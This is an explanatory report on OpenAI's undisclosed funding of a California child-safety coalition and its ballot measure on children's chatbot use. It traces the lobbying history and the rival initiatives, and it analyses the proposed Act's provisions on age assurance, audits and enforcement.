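# OpenAI's undisclosed funding of a child safety coalition in California

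## What was OpenAI found to have paid for, and who was involved?

The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition is a political committee in California that has campaigned for rules on how children use AI chatbots. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up the coalition in January 2026 and, as far as anyone has reported, supplied all its money. Over the following weeks, campaign workers asked child safety groups for endorsements. Some of those groups learned only afterwards that OpenAI was behind the coalition, and at least two then withdrew. The San Francisco Standard broke the story on 1 April 2026 in an article by Emily Shugerman (the Standard report).

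OpenAI's funding of the coalition is the best-documented part of the affair. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats the Standard's description of the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI, but gives no exact sum beyond a pledge of $10 million. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), which enforces California's campaign finance rules, publishes lists of large donors. The FPPC's *November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot* shows a $10,000,000 contribution from an OpenAI company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, and lists no other contributor in support of the ballot measure that the coalition was first formed to promote. The list omits anyone who gave $10,000 or less, so it cannot rule out a few small donors, though they would add little to the total.

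The state also had OpenAI's name on file from early on. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form the company signed on 22 January, lists the committee under a registered name that includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The complaint is about the coalition's website and recruiting emails, which mostly or entirely left the company out.

None of the reports shows OpenAI money going to the nonprofits that the coalition approached. The coalition asked for their endorsements, which some gave. Some headlines are misleading on this point, including that of Wilkins's Futurism article, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, which describes only a coalition seeking endorsements. The difference matters for the nonprofits' reputations, because a group that lent its name without knowing who was behind the request has at worst failed to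 check, and does not have the conflict of interest that comes with depending on a company's money.

OpenAI's charitable arm openly gives money to nonprofits. Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) covers grants to 208 organisations for purposes such as job training and AI literacy. In May 2026 the OpenAI Foundation also appeared among the funders of a new Youth AI Safety Institute at the child advocacy group Common Sense Media. Common Sense Media (2026) also named Anthropic and Pinterest as industry-related funders and said that the institute has sole responsibility for its standards and research. These gifts were public and for other purposes, and neither Gizmodo nor Wilkins connects any of them with an endorsement of the coalition.

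### The people and organisations

The most important executives on OpenAI's side were Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, and Ann O'Leary, vice president for global policy. Lehane spoke for the company when it partnered with Common Sense Media. O'Leary signed the January filing and the August 2026 letter in which OpenAI (2026) told Governor Gavin Newsom that it strongly supported SB 1119, the children's chatbot bill that California later enacted.

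Common Sense Media is a nonprofit that rates media and technology for parents and teachers and lobbies on children's behalf. Jim Steyer founded and runs it. In 2025 it sponsored AB 1064, a bill to restrict minors' access to companion chatbots. (In Sacramento, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that asks for it and campaigns for it; the legislator who carries it is its author.) Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, so the partnership between OpenAI and Common Sense Media in January 2026 came as a surprise. Together they proposed a ballot measure, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Act ("the Act").

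Fairplay, another child advocacy group, did not join Common Sense Media in the deal. Its executive director, Josh Golin, declined to join the coalition after learning of OpenAI's role, and told the Standard that advocates, parents and health professionals should decide how to regulate AI. Encode AI, an AI policy advocacy group, took the same side as Fairplay in the 2026 dispute, though it had been an ally of Common Sense Media a year earlier. Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* lists Encode AI among more than two dozen organisations supporting that bill.

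Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the State Assembly, wrote AB 1064. She chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which a chatbot bill would normally have to pass through. In 2026 she became one of SB 1119's three authors.

### Why chatbots for teenagers became a political issue

A companion chatbot is an AI system that holds humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with its user. Some companies sell such systems as friends or romantic partners. A general assistant like ChatGPT can serve the same purpose for someone who confides in it every day, and whether a law covers that use depends on how it defines "companion chatbot". Common Sense Media said in its May 2026 announcement that more than half of American teenagers regularly chat with AI companions, and that nearly a third find talking with AI at least as satisfying as talking with friends.

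By late 2025 families had begun to sue chatbot companies over suicides and other serious harm to teenagers. That October Governor Newsom spoke of "truly horrific and tragic examples of young people harmed by unregulated tech", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from 'unregulated' AI chatbots*. In March 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) cited a letter that counted at least seven families with suits against OpenAI over teenage suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations. The letter also cited OpenAI's disclosure that more than a million users a week talk to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts. That figure covers users of every age and doesn't show whether the chatbot made anyone worse, and the claims in the lawsuits are allegations until a court rules on them. Still, the suits gave legislators a reason to act and gave OpenAI a direct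 interest in who could sue it and on what grounds.

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general, not including California's, also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that many of the claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

California's legislature had sent Newsom two bills on the subject in September 2025. The stricter one, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence, or engage in sexually explicit exchanges, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *AB 1064*. SB 243 required companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, to tell minors that they are talking to an AI and to remind them to take breaks. Newsom signed SB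 243 but vetoed AB 1064, saying its restrictions were so broad that they might end up banning the products for minors altogether. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, judged the result largely a win for the technology groups that had lobbied on the bills. The veto left Common Sense Media looking for another way to secure restrictions.

### Two ways to make a law in California

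California laws usually go through the legislature. A member introduces a bill, committees hear and amend it, both houses vote, and the governor signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but they almost never do.

A ballot initiative is a proposed law that bypasses the legislature and the governor and goes to the state's voters if enough of them sign a petition for it. The proponents first submit their text to the attorney general, whose office writes the petition's title and summary, and then they collect signatures. An ordinary statute needs signatures equal to 5 per cent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 per cent. That means hundreds of thousands of valid signatures, usually gathered by paid collectors, so most initiatives need a wealthy backer. If a majority votes yes, the proposal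 becomes law.

Legislators cannot amend an initiative statute without voter approval unless the initiative itself allows it, so a loophole may remain for years. Proponents can also use an initiative as leverage. They can withdraw it before it qualifies for the ballot, so they can press legislators to pass an acceptable bill to avoid a public vote. For this reason, the critics cared whether OpenAI withdrew the Act or only shelved it. OpenAI stopped pursuing it in February 2026, but in March EPIC and its allies were still writing to the company to ask for a full withdrawal.

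The money for an initiative passes through a ballot measure committee, a registered body that raises and spends money for or against a measure and must report its donors to the state. Once a committee has raised $1 million, it must also report its ten largest contributors among those who gave at least $10,000 (California Secretary of State, 2026). A charity generally does not have to publish its donors' names. Its donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxes, and federal tax law limits how much lobbying it may do. An informal coalition is a list of organisations that have agreed to put their names to something. It has no legal existence of its own, and nobody has to register it or file accounts for it.

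The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition was legally a committee, but a child safety group that received an email from a "coalition" could reasonably assume it was made up of several similar organisations. The most detailed retelling of the Standard report is *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026). According to Zukas, three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January, and its website listed fourteen member organisations when it launched in March. Zukas writes for a company that sells privacy software and has commercial reasons to dislike online age checks, so the dates and numbers taken from the Standard deserve more weight than the commentary around them.

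Age assurance is any method of estimating or verifying a user's age, from analysing behaviour to checking documents. Press accounts often use the narrower term "age verification", which suggests that every user must show an identity card. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) correctly reports that the Act called for age assurance.

A private right of action lets harmed people sue a company themselves. SB 243 gives a limited one to users who can show that a company's failure to comply injured them. The Act gave enforcement to the state attorney general, and EPIC objected that it would limit families' ability to sue.

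Astroturfing means presenting a campaign as independent public support when an interested party organises or pays for it. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, and plays on "grassroots". Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, looked at the coalition's website for the Standard and applied the term to it. Two months after the Standard report, OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that groups active on AI policy should be honest about whom they represent and should not astroturf.

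### Timeline

- 13 October 2025: Newsom vetoes AB 1064, hours after signing SB 243.
- 9 January 2026: OpenAI and Common Sense Media (2026) announce the Act, which merges the rival ballot initiatives that each had filed.
- 22 January 2026: O'Leary signs the state filing that gives the coalition's registered name.
- 4 February 2026: Technology accountability and child safety groups set out their concerns about the Act in a letter to four legislative committee chairs, Bauer-Kahan among them; Common Cause (2026) hosts the text.
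- 12 February 2026: In a joint statement with Encode AI, Fairplay (2026) welcomes OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the initiative.
- 17 February 2026: State Senator Steve Padilla introduces SB 1119.
- 17 March 2026: The coalition launches publicly.
- 1 April 2026: The San Francisco Standard publishes its report.
- 28 August 2026: OpenAI writes to Newsom in support of SB 1119.
- 10 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 1119, one of 13 bills on children's online safety that he enacts together, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026).

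## Why did OpenAI come to back a children's safety measure?

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists worked against a bill to restrict children's use of chatbots, but by January 2026 the company was paying for a ballot measure that would also impose restrictions. After Newsom vetoed the bill, Common Sense Media responded by proposing stricter rules in a ballot initiative, which a governor could not veto. OpenAI first filed a weaker competing initiative, then agreed to a joint text a month later.

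### AB 1064 and the lobbying against it

Bauer-Kahan's bill began as something much larger. Early versions, as the California Legislature records them, would have created a state board to sort AI products for children by risk. By September 2025 amendments had cut it down to one central rule: nobody could offer a child a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. The official analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), lists six kinds:

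- encouraging self-harm, suicidal thoughts, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from seeking help
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit exchanges
- putting validation of the child's beliefs or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety
- pursuing engagement at the expense of those guardrails

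AB 1064 defined a companion chatbot as one that remembers users in order to personalise its replies, asks unprompted questions about their feelings, and keeps up a conversation about personal matters. That could include ChatGPT. The analysis gives as an example the version that allegedly coached Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, before his suicide in 2025. Raine's parents are suing OpenAI. If the bill had become law and covered ChatGPT, the attorney general could have sought $25,000 per violation from OpenAI, and a child who suffered actual harm could have sued the company.

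An industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) objected that no general-purpose chatbot could meet the test. It said that ordinary weight-loss advice might encourage a user's undisclosed eating disorder, and that a rule putting accuracy ahead of a child's beliefs would cause trouble when a seven-year-old asked about Santa Claus. The coalition argued that companies would therefore shut out everyone under 18. The objection has some force, because the bill's test was what a chatbot could foreseeably do, however carefully its maker had tried to prevent it. The coalition's claim that students would lose tutors and translation tools is weaker, since a tool without all three companion features fell outside the definition.

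The best-known figure for the lobbying is $2.5 million, which an Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2025) attributed to Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group that supported AB 1064. According to the group, technology companies and their coalitions spent at least that much opposing a batch of AI bills in the first six months of the session. State filings show smaller amounts for individual groups. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, found that two trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, had each reported nearly $200,000 for the half-year and CCIA had reported $60,000, while Common Sense Media had reported about $94,000. Those totals also cover many bills, and they stop in June, before the final votes.

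Bauer-Kahan later said that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* found that number hard to verify, but noted that Google and Meta both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on and spent far more in the second half of 2025.

None of these figures shows OpenAI's share separately. The most direct evidence of its role remains KQED's report on its lobbyists. OpenAI also belonged to TechNet, which ran more than a dozen online ads against AB 1064 and thanked Newsom for the veto. Membership is weaker evidence than the lobbying, because Meta and Anthropic were also members and a trade group can take a position that some of its members would not.

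OpenAI had said that it never officially registered opposition, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Big Tech Buying Influence, Threatening Nonprofits, and … Summoning the Antichrist?*. The group, the parent of Tech Oversight California, thought this was probably false. OpenAI's statement could still be true, because a company can lobby against a bill without signing a formal letter of opposition.

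### The veto and the law Newsom signed instead

AB 1064 passed its final votes by 31 to 6 in the Senate and 60 to 8 in the Assembly. Newsom vetoed it on 13 October 2025. Besides warning of an accidental ban, he argued that teenagers have to learn to use AI safely and cannot do so if the state keeps it from them. He called the conduct the bill targeted "abhorrent" and promised to work with legislators on another bill in 2026. Both votes had exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto (54 members in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate), but the legislature dropped the matter in January.

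SB 243, which he did sign, did not ban any product. Along with the procedure for suicidal thoughts, it requires companies to tell users of any age that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Companies must remind minors of this every three hours and take reasonable measures to keep sexually explicit material from them. These protections for minors apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor, and the law does not require it to find out. Injured users can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

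Late amendments weakened SB 243 by removing independent audits and exempting some video game chatbots and smart speakers, and Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and California's pediatricians' association withdrew their support. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, however, came to favour the bill as an alternative to AB 1064. Lima-Strong reported, citing two people briefed on the talks, that Newsom's office was involved in the amendments. Steyer called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", while OpenAI praised its signing.

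On 14 October, the day after the veto, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults as the company rolled out "age-gating". Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office attacked the timing in a press release, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). AB 1064 would not have stopped the sale of erotica to adults, so the plan did not conflict with the bill's aims. But it meant that OpenAI would soon need to distinguish adults from minors, whether or not a law required it.

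### Two rival initiatives

Common Sense Media promised on the day of the veto to bring back a stronger bill. Nine days later, on 22 October, it also filed an initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. Under the proposal, officially summarised in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025), AI products that children were likely to use would have needed risk assessments and risk labels. Companies could not have distributed products with an "unacceptable risk", including certain companion chatbots, to children. The measure would also have authorised new monetary penalties in lawsuits over harm to children from AI or social media, and banned personal smartphones in schools. According to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle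 Moves to the Ballot Box*, it went further than the vetoed bill.

OpenAI responded on 5 December, when Thomas Hiltachk, a Sacramento lawyer, filed the AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act. A company spokesperson confirmed OpenAI's involvement to the Sacramento Bee (Wolffe, *Californians may be asked to weigh in on AI rules*). *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) largely repeats SB 243, including the three-hour reminders and the $1,000 damages, so a company that already complied with SB 243 would have had almost nothing new to do.

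The measure would have made those duties harder for legislators to change later. Legislators can amend an ordinary law by majority vote, but Hiltachk's text would have required a two-thirds vote in each house and allowed only changes that furthered the measure's purposes. Padilla, who had written SB 243 as a starting point and meant to strengthen it, said the initiative was "cynically designed to hijack" his law.

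Hiltachk's text also had a clause that named the California Kids AI Safety Act and provided that, if voters approved both measures, the one with more yes votes would take effect and the other would be void. CalMatters, a nonprofit news site, reported that Common Sense Media's initiative had a similar rule. When two measures conflict, California's constitution already favours the one with more votes, but only for the provisions that conflict. Hiltachk's clause treated the whole of the losing measure as in conflict.

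A rule like this can defeat the stricter of two measures even when most voters want it. Suppose that 10 million people vote:

| Voters | Number | Stricter measure | Weaker measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Want strict rules, but prefer mild ones to none | 5.2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Want mild rules only | 0.6 million | No | Yes |
| Want neither | 4.2 million | No | No |
| Total voting yes | | 5.2 million | 5.8 million |

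Both measures pass, the stricter one with 52 per cent and the weaker one with 58 per cent. The weaker one has more votes, so it becomes law and the stricter one is void, although the 5.2 million people who voted for the stricter one are a majority and would have preferred it. They caused this by voting yes on both measures. If 700,000 of them had voted no on the weaker measure, it would have fallen to 5.1 million votes and the stricter one would have won. But they would have needed to understand the clause and to trust that enough others would vote the same way.

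Competing measures can also cause each other to fail. *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy* (Klaus, Singer and Baldassare, 2025) reports that unsure voters tend to vote no, and that only 35 per cent of the initiatives that reached the ballot since 1911 have passed. If both chatbot measures had failed, SB 243, which OpenAI had welcomed, would have stayed in force. The company would have lost only if the stricter measure had passed with more votes than its own.

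### The January deal

OpenAI nevertheless settled. The joint measure it announced with Common Sense Media on 9 January 2026 was legally OpenAI's December initiative with new contents. The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, 2026), which Hiltachk's law firm submitted the day before, is headed as an amendment to that initiative. Common Sense Media said it had written the new text, but the state's notice to county election officials, *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26030* (Hackeling, 2026), lists Hiltachk as the proponent. In California the proponent can withdraw an initiative, so Common Sense Media had no formal say in whether the lawyer who had filed OpenAI's first measure withdrew this one.

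CalMatters reported that Common Sense Media gave up the school smartphone ban and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of erotic talk. It also gave up its private right of action, which Axios noted was replaced with enforcement by the attorney general. OpenAI gave up a measure that would have required almost nothing of it. It accepted age assurance, annual independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children, none of which SB 243 required.

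OpenAI also contributed money. Press reports in January, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, put its commitment at $10 million or more, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* later repeated the figure as a pledge. The contribution on the FPPC's donor list shows that this was more than an informal promise, but the list does not cover expenses, so it does not show how much the committee spent before OpenAI stopped pursuing the measure. The sum was modest by Californian standards, given that Uber, Lyft and other gig companies spent $200 million in 2020 on an initiative about their drivers' status. Still, it was a serious budget for a petition, since $10 million is about $18 for each signature the Act needed.

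The two sides gave different reasons. Lehane told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the industry's "societal license to be able to operate". He also hoped the measure would become a model for other states. Steyer said that competing measures would confuse voters, and that his group's polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections. Klaus and colleagues had asked a narrower question and found Californians more divided, with 46 per cent concerned about family members using AI for companionship and 43 per cent not concerned.

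Other advocates suspected further motives. John Bennett directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which helped organise the February letter against the Act. In LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, Bennett complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the groups that had worked together on AB 1064. He thought OpenAI wanted the two-thirds rule, which the joint measure kept, because it would make the law hard to strengthen as the technology changed. Some advocates guessed instead that the company feared an outright ban for minors, like Australia's ban on social media for under-16s.

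Lehane's explanation and Bennett's are compatible. An expensive campaign against a well-known children's charity, while bereaved parents were suing the company, would have damaged the trust that Lehane wanted to build. The deal avoided that risk and the lawsuits that the stricter initiative would have allowed. Bennett's theory about the two-thirds rule explains less, because OpenAI's December text already contained the rule and the company didn't need Common Sense Media to get it. The rule was also less of a barrier than he suggested, since AB 1064 had cleared two-thirds in both houses. But any change to the Act would also have had to further its purposes and win the governor's signature.

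### Statute or constitutional amendment?

Early coverage disagreed about what kind of law the Act would be. CalMatters described it as a constitutional amendment that needed 874,641 signatures, and Padilla objected that a rule in the constitution would be too hard to revise. Ballotpedia called it a statute that needed 546,651 signatures.

Ballotpedia was right, because the text that Hiltachk's firm filed amends the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary law. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) calls it a "proposed statutory initiative", and the official title in the California Attorney General's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Products, Including Chatbots* (2026) ends with the words "Initiative Statute". The larger number is the higher threshold for constitutional amendments. Padilla's worry was therefore overstated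 but had some basis. Legislators could have changed the Act without another public vote, but they would have needed more than the simple majority that is enough to change SB 243.

### Why OpenAI shelved the measure

The California Secretary of State (2026) cleared the Act for signature gathering on 10 February. Two days later, Encode AI and Fairplay welcomed OpenAI's decision not to pursue it.

Time was short by then. The state recommended that proponents submit their petitions by 17 April if counties were to check a random sample of the signatures. That left 66 days to collect 546,651 valid signatures, or about 8,300 a day. Opposition was also growing. The letter of 4 February had gone to the chairs of committees that would handle any bill on the subject, and Fairplay and Encode AI said a broad coalition of civil society groups and parents had been ready to fight the initiative.

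Going through the legislature was also a cheaper way to get a law. At the January announcement Steyer said that he expected legislators to produce a comparable package "very soon", and that a fast-tracked law "would save us a lot of money from running a ballot initiative". Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February. By April the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had another bill on chatbots and children before it, Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 2023, according to the committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). It is not clear which of these considerations weighed most with OpenAI, but Steyer's remarks show that the partners had thought of the legislature as an alternative from the start.

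### Did the shelved measure still put pressure on legislators?

Adam Billen of Encode AI has argued that the Act still put pressure on legislators after OpenAI shelved it, because they knew the company could still pay for a petition. If they passed nothing, or passed something OpenAI disliked, the company might revive the Act, and if voters approved it, changing it would require a two-thirds vote in each house. On this view, OpenAI lost little leverage by shelving the Act, as long as the company did not formally withdraw it.

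The ballot deadlines limit this argument. An initiative had to qualify by 25 June to appear on the November 2026 ballot. In February a revival was still possible. By 1 April, when the Standard report appeared, OpenAI would have needed more than 34,000 valid signatures a day to meet the recommended date. After June the company could only have threatened a measure at a later election. The $10 million was not subject to that deadline, however, and the committee was still active in March, when it publicly launched the coalition.

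People often reply to Billen that this kind of bargaining is ordinary in California. About a decade ago, as Klaus and colleagues point out, the legislature created the "offramp" for withdrawing an initiative, and very different campaigners have used it. In June 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, withdrew a privacy initiative after legislators passed the California Consumer Privacy Act. That same week the soft drinks industry got a moratorium on new local soda taxes in return for dropping an initiative to restrict local taxes. Steyer had also described the plan openly to reporters on the day of the announcement.

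The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the tactic is improper in itself. It does not refute Billen, because the offramp produces compromises only because a pending initiative puts pressure on legislators. OpenAI also departed from the usual bargain by setting the Act aside before Padilla had introduced SB 1119. Mactaggart withdrew his measure after a law had passed.

Bennett raised a different problem, this one with Common Sense Media's side of the bargain. He told KQED that advocates normally file a very strong measure and then use it to negotiate with the legislature. The California Kids AI Safety Act fit that pattern, because legislators who wanted to keep it off the ballot would have had to offer strict rules in exchange. After the merger, legislators could satisfy the Act's backers with much weaker rules.

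## What would the measure have done, and whom would it have helped?

The wording of the Act determines how weak those rules were. The official filing, the California Attorney General's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), is 13 pages long and amends the chapter of state law that SB 243 had created three months earlier. It keeps that law's duties and adds a longer list of new ones.

Two letters contain most of the objections. In February, eight advocates, including Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight California, objected to the text point by point in the letter that Common Cause hosts. In March, more than two dozen groups wrote to OpenAI. EPIC, one of the signatories, objected to the limits on lawsuits and said that the protections were too narrow and that companies responsible for the harm should not write the rules.

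LAist reported that Common Sense Media did not directly address the February letter but said the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country. OpenAI did not comment in time for that article. For most clauses, the closest thing to a reply is what the partners said when they announced the Act in January.

### Which products the Act covered

The Act applied to "covered AI systems", meaning software open to the public that mainly simulates human conversation and adapts its replies over several interactions. This was broader than SB 243, which covers only chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs. Common Sense Media said ChatGPT was included. The February letter warned that an exemption for software "used solely for commercial use by business entities" might exclude ChatGPT, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the word "solely", since so many people use ChatGPT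 at home.

The letter's complaint about voice assistants is stronger. SB 243 exempts a smart speaker only if it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor produces replies likely to stir emotions. The Act's exemption from the new duties had no such condition, so it might have covered a talking doll. OpenAI had a partnership with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, though CalMatters noted in January that it had not yet led to any products. The letter also objected to an exemption for chatbots in video games, but that wording came from SB 243.

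### Age assurance

The measure would have required companies to use technology designed to estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18. A company would have had to treat the estimate as the user's real age unless it actually knew otherwise, and to apply protective settings by default if it could not determine an age. The measure would not have required identity documents, but a company could have checked them or relied on an age signal from the user's operating system or app store.

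The Act set no accuracy standard for age-assurance software. If the software classified a 15-year-old as an adult, the company would have had to treat her as one unless it knew her age. The company would have complied with the Act even though she received none of the protections. The main check on such errors was the annual audit, and people could also report "significant failures of age assurance" to the attorney general.

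The February letter raised a different objection, that the ballot measure would make California's existing framework for age signals "effectively optional". That framework, the Digital Age Assurance Act, requires operating systems and app stores to send age signals to apps from January 2027. The measure did say that a company "may" use such a signal in place of its own estimate. If an app store reported that a user was 15 and the company's software estimated 19, the company could have argued that the measure let it rely on its own estimate. But the measure did not repeal the older law, so a court would have had to decide how to apply the two together.

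### Risk assessments and "severe harm"

Every year, a company would have had to assess the "child safety risks" of its product, take proportionate steps to reduce them and publish a policy describing those steps. The Act defined child safety risks as foreseeable risks of "severe harm", and severe harm as "significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm, or threats of violence". The assessment therefore would not have covered a chatbot that made a child severely anxious or dependent but posed no risk of physical injury.

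This was the February letter's first objection, but the letter went too far in saying that the definition "underpins the entire initiative". Several duties did not mention severe harm, including those on eating disorders, graphic violence and sexual content, manipulation, and advertising. Common Sense Media had a fair basis for telling the public that the Act dealt with more than suicide.

But the narrow definition also affected the content rules, which could not require a company to go beyond what was reasonable and age-appropriate, "consistent with" its documented child safety risks. A company accused of letting its chatbot encourage extreme dieting could have argued that its risk assessment, which had to cover only physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, had found no such risk. A court might have rejected that defence, since the Act named dieting separately.

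### Manipulation and simulated romance

The Act covered romantic role-play between chatbots and children only if it involved sexually explicit content, told the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct, or "materially" interfered with real-world relationships. A chatbot could otherwise have played a 14-year-old's boyfriend. Common Sense Media and several news reports described the Act more broadly, saying that it would stop chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with children.

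The other rules on manipulation had fewer conditions. Companies had to take reasonable measures against chatbots claiming to be human or conscious, promoting isolation from family and friends, encouraging secrecy towards parents, discouraging breaks or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The Act listed all of these as examples of statements that would lead a child to believe that the chatbot was human. A chatbot can make a child dependent while admitting that it is software, so a company might have disputed whether the rule applied.

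The February letter also described the Act's definition of sexually explicit conduct as too narrow to cover grooming. That definition comes from federal law and SB 243 already used it, so the Act would have left this gap unchanged.

### Parental controls and crisis alerts

Parents who linked their account to a child's would have been able to turn off the chatbot's memory, keep the child's data out of AI training, set time limits and block access for a child under 13. The company would have had to promote these tools to parents. At the January announcement, Lehane told KQED that making sure parents "have the control" was an essential part of OpenAI's approach. Relying on parents is a weakness because many do not know which chatbots their children use, and a parent who never linked an account would have received neither the controls nor the alerts.

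If a linked account showed "a material risk that the child will suffer severe harm", the company had to notify the parent in a timely manner, unless it had a reasonable basis to believe that doing so was not in the child's best interest. The February letter wrongly said that the clause required certainty that the child "will" suffer harm, overlooking the words "material risk". Its criticism of the exception is sound. An exception makes sense for a child who is in danger at home, but the Act did not say how a company should judge a child's best interest. The regulations it ordered from the attorney general concerned audits, incident reports and a public website, so companies would have made that judgement themselves.

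### Advertising and children's data

The ban on "child targeted advertising" covered only "cross-context behavioral advertising", which in California's privacy law means advertising based on what someone does on other companies' websites and apps. A chatbot company could still have shown children adverts based on their conversations with its own chatbot. OpenAI's current policy is stricter. In *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises no adverts in accounts that it places in its teenage version.

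The Act would have strengthened existing law on selling children's data. A business now needs a parent's consent to sell the data of a child under 13, and the child's own consent if the child is 13 to 15, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. The Act would have required a parent's consent for anyone under 18.

The February letter claimed that OpenAI would escape this rule because it was a nonprofit and the rule applied only to a "business" under the privacy law. That was out of date, because OpenAI's commercial arm had by then become a separate public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, in which the nonprofit foundation received about 26 per cent, according to Fortune (2026). The letter also warned that an exception for "business purposes" could let companies train AI on children's conversations. The concern is reasonable, mainly because even without the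 exception, the rule would not have applied to a company that trained its own model on a child's chats, since it would not have sold them to anyone. The Act dealt with training only through the parental setting, which left it to parents to object.

### Independent audits

Each company would have paid for a yearly audit by an outside body and sent the report to the attorney general. Auditors would have had to test the chatbot's actual replies, using test accounts so that they would not need to read children's messages. The first audits could not have begun until at least 180 days after the attorney general adopted regulations, and the Act set no deadline for adopting them.

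Full audit reports were confidential under the Act. The February letter said this would prevent the public from seeing them and the attorney general from identifying dangerous products. Most of the Act supports that reading. For example, it referred to "aggregated" findings and barred researchers who used its anonymised data from identifying the companies. But the letter did not mention a clause requiring "high-level summaries" of the audit reports to be published in a public registry within 90 days. If each summary named the product, parents could have compared chatbots, though only in as much detail as the attorney general chose to give. Another clause let the attorney general share specific audit information with researchers and child safety groups under confidentiality terms, so the letter somewhat understated their access too.

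### Enforcement and lawsuits

EPIC claims that the Act "limits families' ability to sue." SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), lets anyone injured by a violation of "this chapter" sue the company. The Act put its new duties in the same chapter, so under the old wording families could have sued over those as well. The drafters deliberately prevented this by replacing "this chapter" with the numbers of the three sections that contain SB 243's own duties. They gave the attorney general "exclusive authority" to enforce the new ones.

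The attorney general could have sought up to $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information, but the Act did not define what counted as one violation. A company with 100,000 child users in California and no parental controls might have owed $1,000 if the missing safeguard counted as a single violation, or $100 million if each child counted separately. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected the state's costs to range from millions to tens of millions of dollars a year, and the Act created no fee to cover them. Common Sense Media said the attorney general's investigations and penalties would hold companies to account, but it did not explain why families could not enforce the same rules.

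Another clause barred claims under Section 17200, California's unfair competition law, based on violations of the new duties. That law gives individuals limited remedies, mostly court orders and the return of lost money. It matters more to district attorneys and city attorneys, who can use it to penalise unlawful business practices. Under the Act, they could not have used it against a chatbot company for breaking the new rules, and enforcement of those rules would have depended on one state office.

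The February letter also said that the Act "appears to" prevent class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many, for any harm that AI causes to children. The clause says that the attorney general's exclusive authority does not stop a child, or a parent acting for a child, from suing individually for actual harm under other state laws. It seems meant to protect such suits, and it does not expressly forbid class actions. But it applies only to someone suing "not as a class representative or member of a class", and a company's lawyers would surely have argued that the drafters meant to bar class actions.

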